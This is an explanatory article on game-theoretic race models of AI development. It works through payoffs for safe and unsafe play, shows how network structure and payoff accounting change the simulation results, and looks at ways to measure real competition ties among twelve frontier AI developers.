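# The real network of ties among AI developers, and how to measure it for race models

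## What is a race model, and what is a network of developers?

A race model is a mathematical model in which several developers compete for a prize that goes to the first to finish, and each can go faster by taking less care. Researchers have applied such models to artificial intelligence since at least 2013, because AI companies compete to build the most capable systems and careless work could cause a serious accident. A network of developers is a record of the ties between them, such as selling to the same customers, holding shares in one another, or hiring each other's staff. These ties matter because the outcome of some race models depends on who competes with whom and who copies whom. Modellers have mostly used invented networks. The real network among frontier developers, the dozen or so companies that train general-purpose AI at or near the best current level, has to be found by observation.

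### The race in words

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from no precautions to total safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. The other teams' safety levels do not affect this probability.

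Later models spread the race over many rounds and reduce the choice to two options. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), each developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. Playing SAFE costs money, while playing UNSAFE avoids that cost and moves the developer ahead faster. Intermediate products bring in a small benefit each round, and the first developer to complete the last step wins a far larger prize, which is split if several finish together. A developer that plays UNSAFE may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings, with a probability that rises with the share of rounds it played UNSAFE. It may also be detected in any round it plays UNSAFE, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

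Whether this is a dilemma depends on the numbers, which is easy to miss in loose talk about races. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, describe a two-company version small enough to work through by hand. The prize is 100 points and the race lasts nine rounds on average. In each round a company earns 1 point if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe; if they differ, the unsafe one earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever is ahead at the end takes the prize, and only then runs a risk of losing everything. That risk grows with the winner's share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum that the experimenter sets. Suppose each company picks one course and keeps to it. Its expected total, in points, is then:

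| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 30 percent the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Playing unsafe scores higher whatever the rival does, so both choose it, and each ends with 47.6 points when it could have had 59 if both had played safe. At 10 percent there is no dilemma, because both companies do slightly better if both play unsafe. (The points don't include harm to anyone outside the race.) At 60 percent and above, each company does best by matching its rival, so it needs to know or guess what the other is doing. Han and colleagues find a middle range of risk in their own model where unsafe play spreads even though everyone would be better off playing safe.

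### Why it matters whom a developer watches

People who play this game do pay attention to their opponent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of participants play the same two-player race and varied the maximum risk. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, participants played no safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Participants were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one full version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Both findings come from after-the-fact analysis of 338 people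 in a laboratory game, which is weak evidence for how a company would behave. Still, the response to the opponent's last move fits a strategy that Han and colleagues had already included in their model, in which a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

A race model with more than two developers has to specify which rivals affect each developer. In the version that Pham and colleagues use for three to five companies, all rivals count equally, because a company's earnings in a round depend on how many of them play safe and not on which ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead puts developers on a network. Each developer races against and copies only its neighbours, and is more likely to copy a neighbour that has done better. Each link therefore represents both competition and imitation.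 This is convenient in a simulation but doubtful as a description of companies, because a small laboratory may study everything OpenAI publishes without ever taking a customer from it.

Cimpeanu and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like. They argue that some developers have far more links than others, but they base this on studies of alliances between firms and co-authorship among scientists, neither of which is about frontier AI.

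### A network of five firms

In a network of five imaginary firms, A to E, each firm is a node, and a recorded relation between two firms is a tie. If A competes for customers with all four others, and B and C also compete with each other, the network has five of the ten possible ties. A network with all ten would be complete. A firm's degree is the number of other firms it has ties to, so A has degree 4, B and C have degree 2, and D and E have degree 1. A is the hub, a node with far more ties than most others.

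Clustering is the tendency of firms that have a tie to the same third firm to also have a tie to each other. Clustering is complete around B, because its only two rivals, A and C, are also rivals of each other. A has four rivals, which form six pairs, and only one of those pairs competes, so clustering around A is low.

Competition is a mutual tie, since if A is B's rival, B is also A's. Hiring ties have a direction. If E hired twelve engineers from D last year and D hired three from E, there are two ties, one in each direction, weighted by the number of engineers hired. Ties can also have dates. If A bought a tenth of D in March 2024 and sold the stake in 2026, that tie has a direction, a weight, and start and end dates, so it belongs on a map of the firms for 2025 but not on one for 2027.

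All the ties of one kind form a layer, and the layers of this small network differ greatly. A is the hub of the competition layer but has no hiring ties. D and E do all the hiring, though each has only one rival. Which firm is the hub therefore depends on the layer.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of real ties in roughly this form, built from an automated search of news articles, press releases and company blogs since November 2022. One entry records Amazon's September 2023 agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion for a minority stake. That tie is directed, weighted and dated. Another entry records a partnership between IBM and OpenAI in August 2026 as mutual. Entries also have a status, because some ties are only plans. For example, ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips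 in 2026 if Nvidia got permission to sell them in China, and the dataset lists that purchase as proposed.

When Cen and colleagues measure how concentrated the network is, they count relationships month by month and ignore the amount of money involved, so a small pilot project can have the same weight as a stake worth billions.

### Twelve developers

The ownership of frontier AI developers changed a good deal during 2026. xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February and renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). It is still called xAI below. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its own public offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has not listed yet, but the newsletter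 writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to in 2027.

| Developer | Owner or origin | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlisted; Microsoft has invested over $13 billion | Makes ChatGPT and the GPT models |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | Makes Claude; former OpenAI staff founded it |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, Google's parent | Makes Gemini, inside a group that also sells computing to rivals |
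| Meta | Listed company | Trains its own large models and has released many for download |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Makes Grok |
| Microsoft | Listed company | Trains its own models while selling OpenAI's |
| Mistral | Founded in Paris in 2023 | The only European developer of the twelve |
| DeepSeek | Grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer | Releases strong models that rivals can download and study |
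| Alibaba | Listed company | Makes the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business |
| Moonshot | Founded in Beijing in 2023 | Makes the Kimi models |
| ByteDance | Chinese company that created TikTok | Makes the Doubao models and buys chips on a very large scale |
| Zhipu | Grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing | Makes the GLM models |

The list has a low bar for inclusion because a race model needs the pursuers as well as the leader. Ten of the twelve developers are among the 36 model providers from which Cen and colleagues started their search. Moonshot and Zhipu are not, so the dataset probably undercounts their ties. Deciding which companies to treat as a single node also takes judgement. Cen and colleagues fold DeepMind into Google for their analysis, and xAI could equally be treated as part of SpaceX.

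Twelve developers make 66 pairs, few enough for a researcher to check by hand. That would be impractical for the scale-free networks that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate, which have 1,000 developers and about 2,000 links.

### Five kinds of tie

Five kinds of tie between these developers are worth distinguishing: competition, money and supply, hiring, joint work, and knowledge that passes without an agreement. Each could inform a different part of a race model, though the match is approximate and some kinds could inform two parts.

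Competition determines whose success changes a developer's payoff, because competitors share the sales in each round, and when one wins the prize, the others lose it. Of the five layers, it is the only one a race model can hardly do without. Awkwardly, Cen and colleagues label competition in their raw data but filter it out of the network they analyse.

Money and supply (investment, ownership, the sale of chips and computing time) affect how much a developer cares about a rival's profit. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call enmity, which runs from zero, where a team does not mind who builds the AI, to one, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. They give every pair of teams the same enmity but mention in a footnote that it could differ between teams. Shareholdings are one way to estimate those differences. Microsoft gains when OpenAI does well,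 so its enmity towards OpenAI ought to be lower than, say, xAI's. The shares give OpenAI no similar reason to want Microsoft to do well, so a modeller should enter the tie in one direction only. Supply also affects speed, because a developer with more chips can go faster without skimping on safety.

Hiring is a plausible guide to whom a developer imitates. People who change jobs bring their working habits with them, whether careful or careless, so a company that hires many people from one rival has a good chance of picking up that rival's habits. New staff may also know roughly how far their old employer had got. But hiring is a flawed measure of imitation, since someone who left a company because they disliked how it handled safety is unlikely to recommend its methods to their next employer.

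Joint work includes shared research, common standards, safety tests that two developers run together, and formal agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and shared technology as ways to reduce enmity, and in their model less enmity always means less danger. But partners in a joint project also learn about each other's progress, and danger in the model is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Joint projects could therefore raise or lower the danger, and a modeller who records them only as friendly ties assumes that they lower it.

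Knowledge also passes between developers without an agreement. A developer can read a rival's papers, take apart a model that the rival has released, or train its own model on the rival's outputs (distillation). These ties affect what a developer knows about a rival's progress, and they can affect that progress too. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all the teams know where the others stand, the leader's level of safety depends on its margin over the runner-up. Knowledge that helps the runner-up catch up therefore makes the leader less careful.

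## What do race models predict on different networks?

The main race model that runs on a network is by Cimpeanu and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2022). It runs a separate copy of Han and colleagues' two-developer race along every tie. In the simulations, unsafe development becomes much rarer when a few developers have far more ties than everyone else. But this result depends on adding up what each developer earns from all its ties. When the modellers divide that total by the number of ties, the effect nearly vanishes.

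### What a developer earns

Each developer in this model is either a safe firm, which plays SAFE in every round of a race, or an unsafe firm, which plays UNSAFE in every round. The model has eight parameters.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values simulated |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of playing SAFE for one round | 1 |
| b | Market income that two rivals share each round | 4 |
| s | Speed of an unsafe firm, where a safe firm's speed is 1 | 1 to 5 |
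| B | Prize for finishing the race | 10,000 |
| W | Rounds that a safe firm needs to finish | 100 or 1,000,000 |
| q | Chance per round that an unsafe firm's conduct comes to light | 0 to 1 |
| r | Chance that a disaster wipes out an unsafe firm's earnings | 0 to 1 |
| β | Strength with which earnings guide imitation | 1 |

(The paper's own symbols for q and r are p_fo and p_r.) Rivals split the market income in proportion to their speeds. If an unsafe firm's conduct comes to light, it sells nothing in that round and its rival takes the whole market, unless the rival is in the same trouble. Suppose that s is 1.5, W is 100, and q and r are both 0.5. A firm's average earnings per round against one rival are then:

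| Pairing | Formula | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c | 1.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | (1 − r)[sB/W + (1 − q)sb/(s + 1)] | 75.6 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | (1 − r)[sB/2W + (1 − q²)b/2] | 38.25 |

Cimpeanu and colleagues print 1 − q in the last formula of their payoff matrix, but their text derives 1 − q². The table uses 1 − q², which matches the matrix in the original model by Han and colleagues. Using the printed formula would change the result only slightly here, to 38.

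Nearly all of these earnings come from the prize. Two safe firms finish together, so each gets half of 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 50 per round. An unsafe firm needs only about 67 rounds, so if it wins alone it gets 150 per round, which the risk of disaster halves. Counting earnings per round favors speed. Two unsafe firms split the same 10,000 as two safe ones, but the model counts this as 75 per round each before the risk of disaster, as if they could start on another prize immediately. If the model counted total earnings per race instead, two unsafe firms would almost never do better than two safe ones in a 100-round race.

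Detection hardly matters in a race this short. Without detection (q = 0), the four figures would be 51, 0.6, 76.2 and 38.5. A later paper on rewards and penalties in the same race, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, leaves detection out.

With the numbers in the table, two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, as the companies do in the two-player game when the maximum risk is 30 percent.

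### Short races and long races

Han and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the early regime, the race is short and the prize per round (B/W) is far larger than the market income b. In the late regime, the race is so long that B/W is negligible compared with b. With the values above, B/W is 100 in a race of 100 rounds and 0.01 in a race of a million rounds, while b is 4 in both.

For short races on a complete network, the model has two thresholds for r, the risk of disaster. Developers as a group earn more from safe play when r is above 1 − 1/s, but safe play spreads by imitation only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). The second, stricter threshold comes from comparing a safe firm with an unsafe firm when each meets both kinds of rival equally often. In the worked example, the safe firm's two payoffs add up to 52.8 and the unsafe firm's to 113.85, so unsafe play spreads. When s is 1.5, the thresholds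 are 0.33 and 0.78. The range between them is the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads even though developers would all earn more from safe play. It is unknown where frontier AI lies on this scale. Han (2023) points out in *Evolutionary game theory* that data on the risks and gains of cutting corners are usually not available early in a technology's development.

The dilemma zone gets wider when more than two teams compete for the same prize, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. For N teams, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. With five teams, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94. With twelve, the number on the working list of frontier developers, the upper threshold would be 0.98.

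In long races, the dilemma can reverse. Suppose that W is a million, the chance of detection is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 0.1. Two unsafe firms then earn 1.16 each per round, and two safe firms earn only 1.01 each. But when a safe firm has an unsafe rival, the safe firm earns 2.04, because detection often leaves it with the whole market, and the rival earns 0.88. Safe play therefore spreads, even though the developers would all earn more by playing unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this situation, but they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. They also tested a version in which a disaster hits the other firms in the race as well, but neither version counts harm to the public. Every statement in this literature that some behaviour is collectively better likewise leaves out that harm.

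### How choices spread

At the start of a simulation each developer gets one of the two strategies at random. It races all its neighbours and adds up the earnings. Then the program picks a developer A at random and one of A's neighbours, B, also at random. A copies B's strategy with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(β(fA − fB))),

where fA and fB are the two developers' total earnings. If they earn the same, p is one half. If β were zero, every decision would be a coin toss, and the larger β is, the more reliably a developer copies a richer neighbour and ignores a poorer one.

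Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1, so in a short race chance has almost no effect on whether one developer copies another. If B earns 22.8 more than A, the chance that A doesn't copy B is about one in eight billion. With a β of 0.1, the value that Han and colleagues use for most of their results, A would copy B 91 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han got the best fit with a β of 0.01 for their laboratory game, which had a much smaller prize. Developers in the network model also never experiment. They can only copy what a neighbour already does, so a population that has become entirely safe or entirely unsafe stays that way.

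### The four networks

The simplest of the four networks is complete. It has 100 developers, and each one races the other 99.

The square lattice places 1,024 developers on a 32 by 32 grid. Each developer races the four next to it, and the grid wraps round at the edges so that those on the edge also have four neighbours. The lattice adds structure to the population without making any developer more central than the others.

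The other two networks are scale-free, with 1,000 developers each and an average degree of 4. Both grow one developer at a time, and in both the share of developers with k ties is proportional to 1/k³ (a power law with exponent 3), so developers with 20 ties are about an eighth as common as developers with 10. In the Barabási–Albert model, each newcomer forms ties to two existing developers and is more likely to choose those that already have many ties, which is called preferential attachment. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin model, each newcomer picks an existing tie at random and connects to the developers at both ends. This also favours developers with many ties, since a random tie is more likely to be one of theirs. But each newcomer also forms a triangle with the two developers it connects to, so clustering is much higher than in a Barabási–Albert network.

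Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks of each scale-free kind and ran the simulation 25 times on each network. They used different population sizes partly because of computing time, since some networks take longer to settle than others.

### Why a hub can afford to be safe

Suppose a safe hub has k neighbours. One is an unsafe firm tied only to the hub, and the rest are safe. With the payoffs worked out above, the hub earns 51 from each safe neighbour and 1.8 from the unsafe one, or 51(k − 1) + 1.8 in total. The unsafe firm earns 75.6.

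If the hub has two ties (k = 2), it earns 52.8, which is less than the unsafe firm earns, so it copies that firm. If the remaining safe neighbour has no other ties, that neighbour soon copies the hub. All three firms are then unsafe, and the hub earns 76.5, compared with 102 if all three were safe. If the hub has three ties (k = 3), it earns 103.8 and the unsafe firm copies it. Every firm is then safe, and the hub earns 153.

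In the two scale-free models every newcomer arrives with two ties, so an opponent in the simulation is a little stronger than this one. An unsafe firm with two safe neighbours earns 151.2, and the hub needs four ties to beat it (154.8). As a rule of thumb, a safe firm earns more than an unsafe neighbour when it has somewhat more than one and a half times as many ties. No firm on a lattice has this advantage, because all firms have the same number of ties. An unsafe firm surrounded by safe ones earns 302.4, while each of its safe neighbours earns only 154.8. Even along a straight border between a safe region and an unsafe one, the unsafe firms earn more (190.35 against 154.8), so the border moves into the safe region.

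An unsafe hub also has a high payoff at first, because its safe neighbours are easy to beat. But when they copy it, its payoff from each of them drops from 75.6 to 38.25. A safe hub gains from being copied. Suppose a safe hub and an unsafe hub race each other, and each has ten followers that copy it. The safe hub's payoff is 511.8 and the unsafe hub's is 458.1, so the unsafe hub switches to safe play, and its followers do too. When the two hubs have the same number of followers, the safe hub has the higher payoff as long as each has at least six.

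In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) show the same process in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation in place of safety. In one of their runs, cooperation rose sharply just after the last uncooperative hub began to cooperate, because its followers then did the same.

### What the simulations found

On the lattice, unsafe play took over in nearly the same conditions as on the complete network, apart from a little safe play near the top of the dilemma zone. A lattice with eight neighbours per developer gave similar results.

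On the scale-free networks, unsafe play in short races was rarer across nearly the whole range of speeds and risks. Hubs were more likely to play safe than other developers, most clearly in the upper part of the dilemma zone. The zone shrank but did not disappear, because an uneven network did not help at its lower end. The payoffs suggest why it did not help there. At a disaster risk of 0.35, two unsafe developers earn 49.7 each, almost as much as two safe ones, and a safe hub competing with an unsafe hub that has an equal following would need 76 followers instead of six. Few developers in a network of 1,000 have that many ties.

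Clustering made the effect stronger. At disaster risks of 0.5 and 0.65, unsafe play was clearly less common in the more clustered Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin networks than in the Barabási–Albert networks. This is probably because a safe hub's followers also have ties to each other in a clustered network, so they earn 51 from one another and are less likely to switch to unsafe play.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then turned some developers into "zealots", which play safe whatever they or their neighbours earn. They converted developers in order from most to least connected. In short races inside the dilemma zone, unsafe play among the other developers fell steeply as the hubs were converted. It levelled off soon after the best-connected of the developers with a middling number of ties were converted too. Unsafe play fell less steeply when the conversions started with those middling developers and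 left the largest hubs until last. On the complete network, turning a tenth of the population into zealots had very little effect on the others. Giving the zealots extra speed or enormous extra earnings, as a rough stand-in for government support, helped only slightly.

In long races, a single zealot in the largest hub, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make every developer choose safety. This result is less impressive as a guide to the frontier, where one developer out of twelve is 8 percent of the population. The zealot also has this effect when developers would earn more by taking risks, so it can reduce their earnings in the model.

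Another drawback of long races is that scale-free networks encourage unsafe play in them, mostly where it raises developers' earnings but occasionally where it lowers them. This is probably because hubs earn so much. With a detection chance of 0.6 and a disaster risk of 0.3, an unsafe hub with 50 unsafe neighbours earns about 45 per round, while a small safe firm with two ties can earn at most 4.1. The small firm therefore copies the hub, even though everyone would earn slightly more if all firms played safe. Firms in that situation copy whatever the hubs do, whether it is safe or unsafe.

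### When earnings no longer add up

All these results assume that each developer keeps the sum of its earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues instead divide that total by the developer's number of ties, in their supplementary material, scale-free networks behave much like the complete network and the lattice. They still have slightly less unsafe play in the dilemma zone of short races, but in one part of the late regime they have more, and the unsafe play there is undesirable.

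When payoffs are averaged per tie, the hub with three ties gets 34.6 instead of 103.8, while the unsafe firm, which has only one tie, still gets 75.6. The hub therefore now copies the unsafe firm. More ties would not prevent this, because no safe firm can average more than 51 per tie. An unsafe firm averages more than that whenever more than about a third of its neighbours are safe.

Researchers who study cooperation on networks had known about this problem for years. Szolnoki and colleagues paid each player a blend of its total earnings and its earnings per tie, and gradually shifted the weight from the total to earnings per tie. Cooperation declined throughout the shift, and with earnings per tie alone it was no more common than on networks where everyone has the same number of ties. Hubs stayed mostly cooperative until almost the end of the shift, but they lost their position more and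 more often. The race payoffs behave similarly. A safe hub with ten ties beats the one-tie unsafe firm if total earnings have a weight of only 7 percent, while a hub with three ties needs 59 percent. So a modest advantage from size may be enough to protect large hubs.

Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, reached a similar result by charging players for each tie. Even a fairly small charge removed the benefit of an uneven network. In the hub example, a charge of 15 per tie in each round would leave the three-tie hub with 58.8 and the unsafe firm with 60.6, which would reverse the result. On a complete network the same charge would make no difference, because every firm would pay the same amount. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) makes the general point that, when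 players add up their earnings across their ties, shifting or rescaling every payoff can change which strategy succeeds. To fit such a model to real companies, a modeller would therefore need to know what a rivalry costs and earns in absolute terms, not just which strategy pays better.

Whether to add up a developer's payoffs across its ties depends on what a tie represents. Adding up is reasonable for a company that sells different products in separate markets and can win each one independently. It is hard to defend if the prize is a single general-purpose system that would win everywhere at once, because a network of 1,000 developers with 2,000 ties then has 2,000 separate prizes, worth 20 million in total, and a hub with 50 ties runs 50 races without slowing down in any of them. For a single prize, the N-team race of Han and colleagues is the better model. Extra rivals make the dilemma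 worse in that model, whereas extra safe rivals protect a safe hub in the network model, so the two give opposite answers about whether a leading developer with many competitors can be careful without losing out.

Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest easing the pressures of a race by making the network more uneven. That advice is premature, because the result depends heavily on how the model counts payoffs. If developers compete for one prize, the model does not support a policy that concentrates ties on a few of them.

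### Other assumptions

The model uses the same network for competing and copying, and the hub example depends on this. The unsafe firm adopts safety only because it copies the hub it races against. If it copied some other unsafe firm instead, the hub's higher earnings would have no effect on it. A developer with many imitators and few rivals is more worrying. Suppose a safe developer has two rivals, one safe and one unsafe with no other ties, while fifty small firms outside its markets copy its methods. It earns 52.8, so it switches to unsafe play and then earns 113.85. A small safe firm with two safe rivals of its own earns 102 and would switch too. The developer's influence spreads the unsafe strategy because it has as many imitators as a hub but earns less than one.

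Ties in the simulation are also permanent, so no developer can leave a market, merge with a rival or stop racing against one that behaves recklessly. Cimpeanu and colleagues mention changing ties only as a subject for later research. Real companies do change their ties, as xAI's merger with SpaceX shows, and a developer might do so in response to how safely its partners behave.

Density may matter as much as unevenness. With an average degree of 4, 0.4 percent of possible ties exist among 1,000 developers, but 36 percent exist among twelve. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) started with populations in which nobody cooperated and let cooperators appear by chance. As the average degree rose, cooperation became less common when players added up their earnings but more common when they averaged them. If the race model behaves the same way, the benefit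 that Cimpeanu and colleagues found in large, sparse networks would be weaker in a small, dense one, even if earnings were calculated as they were in their model.

Cimpeanu and colleagues cite Schilling and Phelps's 2007 study of alliances and Newman's 2004 study of co-authors as evidence for uneven networks. Another weakness of this evidence is that both studies are about cooperation, whereas a tie in the model is a race for a prize. Whether any real network of ties among AI developers is scale-free is a separate question, because a network can be uneven without being scale-free.

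### Models since 2022

Later work has done little to test the network result. *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, summarises the same simulations without adding new ones. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) repeats the finding and proposes studying conditional strategies next. Cimpeanu and colleagues had expected conditional strategies to matter little in short races and more in long ones, at least where everyone has the same number of ties. The 2022 overview also describes a remedy that doesn't depend on hubs, in which pairs of developers can promise each other to play safe and accept a penalty if they break the promise. At every level of risk and speed, this produces high levels of whichever behaviour is best for the group.

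Recent race models, including the one that Pham and colleagues had language models play, add other details but leave out the network. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a constant rate as research and institutions improve. In its "pacing profile" strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The firm in front races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, and otherwise both race. Extending the model to a dozen firms would mean deciding whose progress each leader waits for, and therefore specifying the ties among them.

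The March 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-take-all races. It points out that several advanced systems might coexist, and that laboratories can run safety tests together or share exceptional profits. With several prizes, adding up a developer's earnings would be easier to justify. But if rivals also share profits, one firm's win is no longer only the other's loss, and the payoffs along the tie between them would have to change too.

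## Which developers compete with each other?

The competition layer is the first one a race model needs, but researchers seldom measure it. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that most pairs of frontier developers compete for at least some customers, and that some pairs compete far more than others. The largest uncertainty is how much Chinese developers compete with US and European ones. These pairings make up 35 of the 66 pairs on the working list.

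### Closeness in products and in technology

A rival's research can hurt a company by drawing away its customers, or help it by producing ideas the company can use. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates these effects by measuring two kinds of closeness between firms. Two firms are close in products if their sales are spread across industries in similar proportions, and close in technology if their patents are spread similarly across technical fields.

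Both measures use the cosine. If aₖ is the share of A's revenue that comes from product k, and bₖ is the same for B, then

closeness of A and B = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²).

The result is 1 for firms with the same mix of products and 0 for firms with no product in common. Three imaginary developers sell coding tools, chat and image generation between them. Their revenue shares from these products, in that order, are (0.6, 0.4, 0) for A, (0.5, 0.5, 0) for B and (0, 0.2, 0.8) for C.

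| Pair | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.721 × 0.707 = 0.510 | 0.98 |
| A and C | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.721 × 0.825 = 0.595 | 0.13 |
| B and C | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.707 × 0.825 = 0.583 | 0.17 |

The formula ignores size. If B had a hundredth of A's revenue, the two would still score 0.98, although A would hardly notice B.

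Firms that are close in technology are often not close in products, and vice versa. In the 2010 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues give IBM and Intel a score of 0.76 in technology but only 0.01 in products, because IBM sold computers and Intel sold chips. IBM and Apple, which both sold desktop computers, score 0.64 in technology and 0.65 in products. Across a sample of 715 US firms, a firm's market value was 2.4 percent higher when firms close to it in technology did 10 percent more research, and 0.7 percent lower when its product rivals did. When Bloom and colleagues left out either measure, the effect of the other was no longer statistically significant. Because the two effects can hide each other, it is risky to use one tie for both rivalry and imitation, as Cimpeanu and colleagues do.

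### Rivals from company filings

Few AI developers publish their revenue by product, but Hoberg and Phillips (2016), in *Text-Based Network Industries and Endogenous Product Differentiation*, identify rivals using only a description of what each firm sells. US law requires listed companies to include this description in their annual report (the 10-K). Hoberg and Phillips collect the nouns in each description, drop any that more than a quarter of firms use, and calculate the cosine similarity between each pair of word lists. Two firms count as rivals if they score above 21.32 percent. They chose that cut-off so that 2.05 percent of all pairs would be rivals, as in a standard industry classification.

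Industry codes treat every firm in an industry as a rival of every other, which assumes a complete network. The text method allows two firms to share a rival without being rivals themselves. In one of Hoberg and Phillips's examples, firm A is 25 percent similar to B and 27 percent similar to C, so it competes with both, but B and C are only 17 percent similar, too little to count as rivals. The text method also matches the competitors that managers name in their own reports better than industry codes do. Since 2025 the Hoberg-Phillips Data Library has also offered a version based on embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers instead of matching its words one by one.

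The method would need changes before it could map competition among frontier developers. Of the owners on the working list, only Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long records of 10-K filings, and those filings describe advertising and office software as well as AI. SpaceX's filings will also describe its rocket business. Hoberg and Phillips suggest company web pages as an alternative, and a researcher could use only the pages about each developer's models.

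Suppliers that are also rivals are harder to classify. Hoberg and Phillips remove a pair of firms if more than 1 percent of inputs flow between their industries, on the assumption that such firms are supplier and customer. This affects only 4 percent of pairs in their data, but among frontier AI developers it could remove some of the most important rivalries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Google and Microsoft both supply Anthropic with computing and resell its models. Both also compete with Anthropic by selling models of their own.

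### What customers do

The best public data on how people use AI models come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyse over 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) that passed through OpenRouter. Programming and technology made up more than 80 percent of the use of Anthropic's models and, by late 2025, about 58 percent for OpenAI's. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models.

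These figures are enough for a rough calculation of closeness. The smaller shares in the table are guesses.

| Developer | Programming and technology | Roleplay and chat | Everything else | Closeness to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Nationality doesn't explain the differences. Programming accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the use of Alibaba's Qwen models, which puts Alibaba closer to Anthropic than DeepSeek is. It accounted for over 80 percent of xAI's use during most of the period but only about 18 percent of Google's by the end. The mix of tasks also changes fast. Science tasks fell from more than half of OpenAI's tokens to less than 15 percent during 2025, so a map of this layer could be out of date within a year. OpenRouter's data also leave out use of ChatGPT and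 other developers' own apps.

Developers with similar customers don't necessarily take them from each other. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked at how model use on OpenRouter changed when new models came out. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of DeepSeek did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users without a visible loss for any competitor. These results don't establish that competition is weak, because OpenRouter's daily traffic grew about fivefold during the three months of these releases. A developer could have lost many new customers to a rival without its own use falling.

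Other evidence suggests that customers try the alternatives. Fradkin found that two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, each used a mix of models, with Claude first and Gemini a strong second. Even among the most loyal groups of new users that Aubakirova and colleagues identify, only about 40 percent were still using the same model five months later. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) find that the share of firms using several models has grown, but that most firms still do most of their work with one, which suggests that they are only experimenting with the others.

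Rivals can also affect each other when no customer moves, and a measure based only on switching would miss this. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that freely downloadable models limit what closed developers can charge for a given quality, even if no users leave. In a 2026 version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that open models are priced about 90 percent below comparable closed ones.

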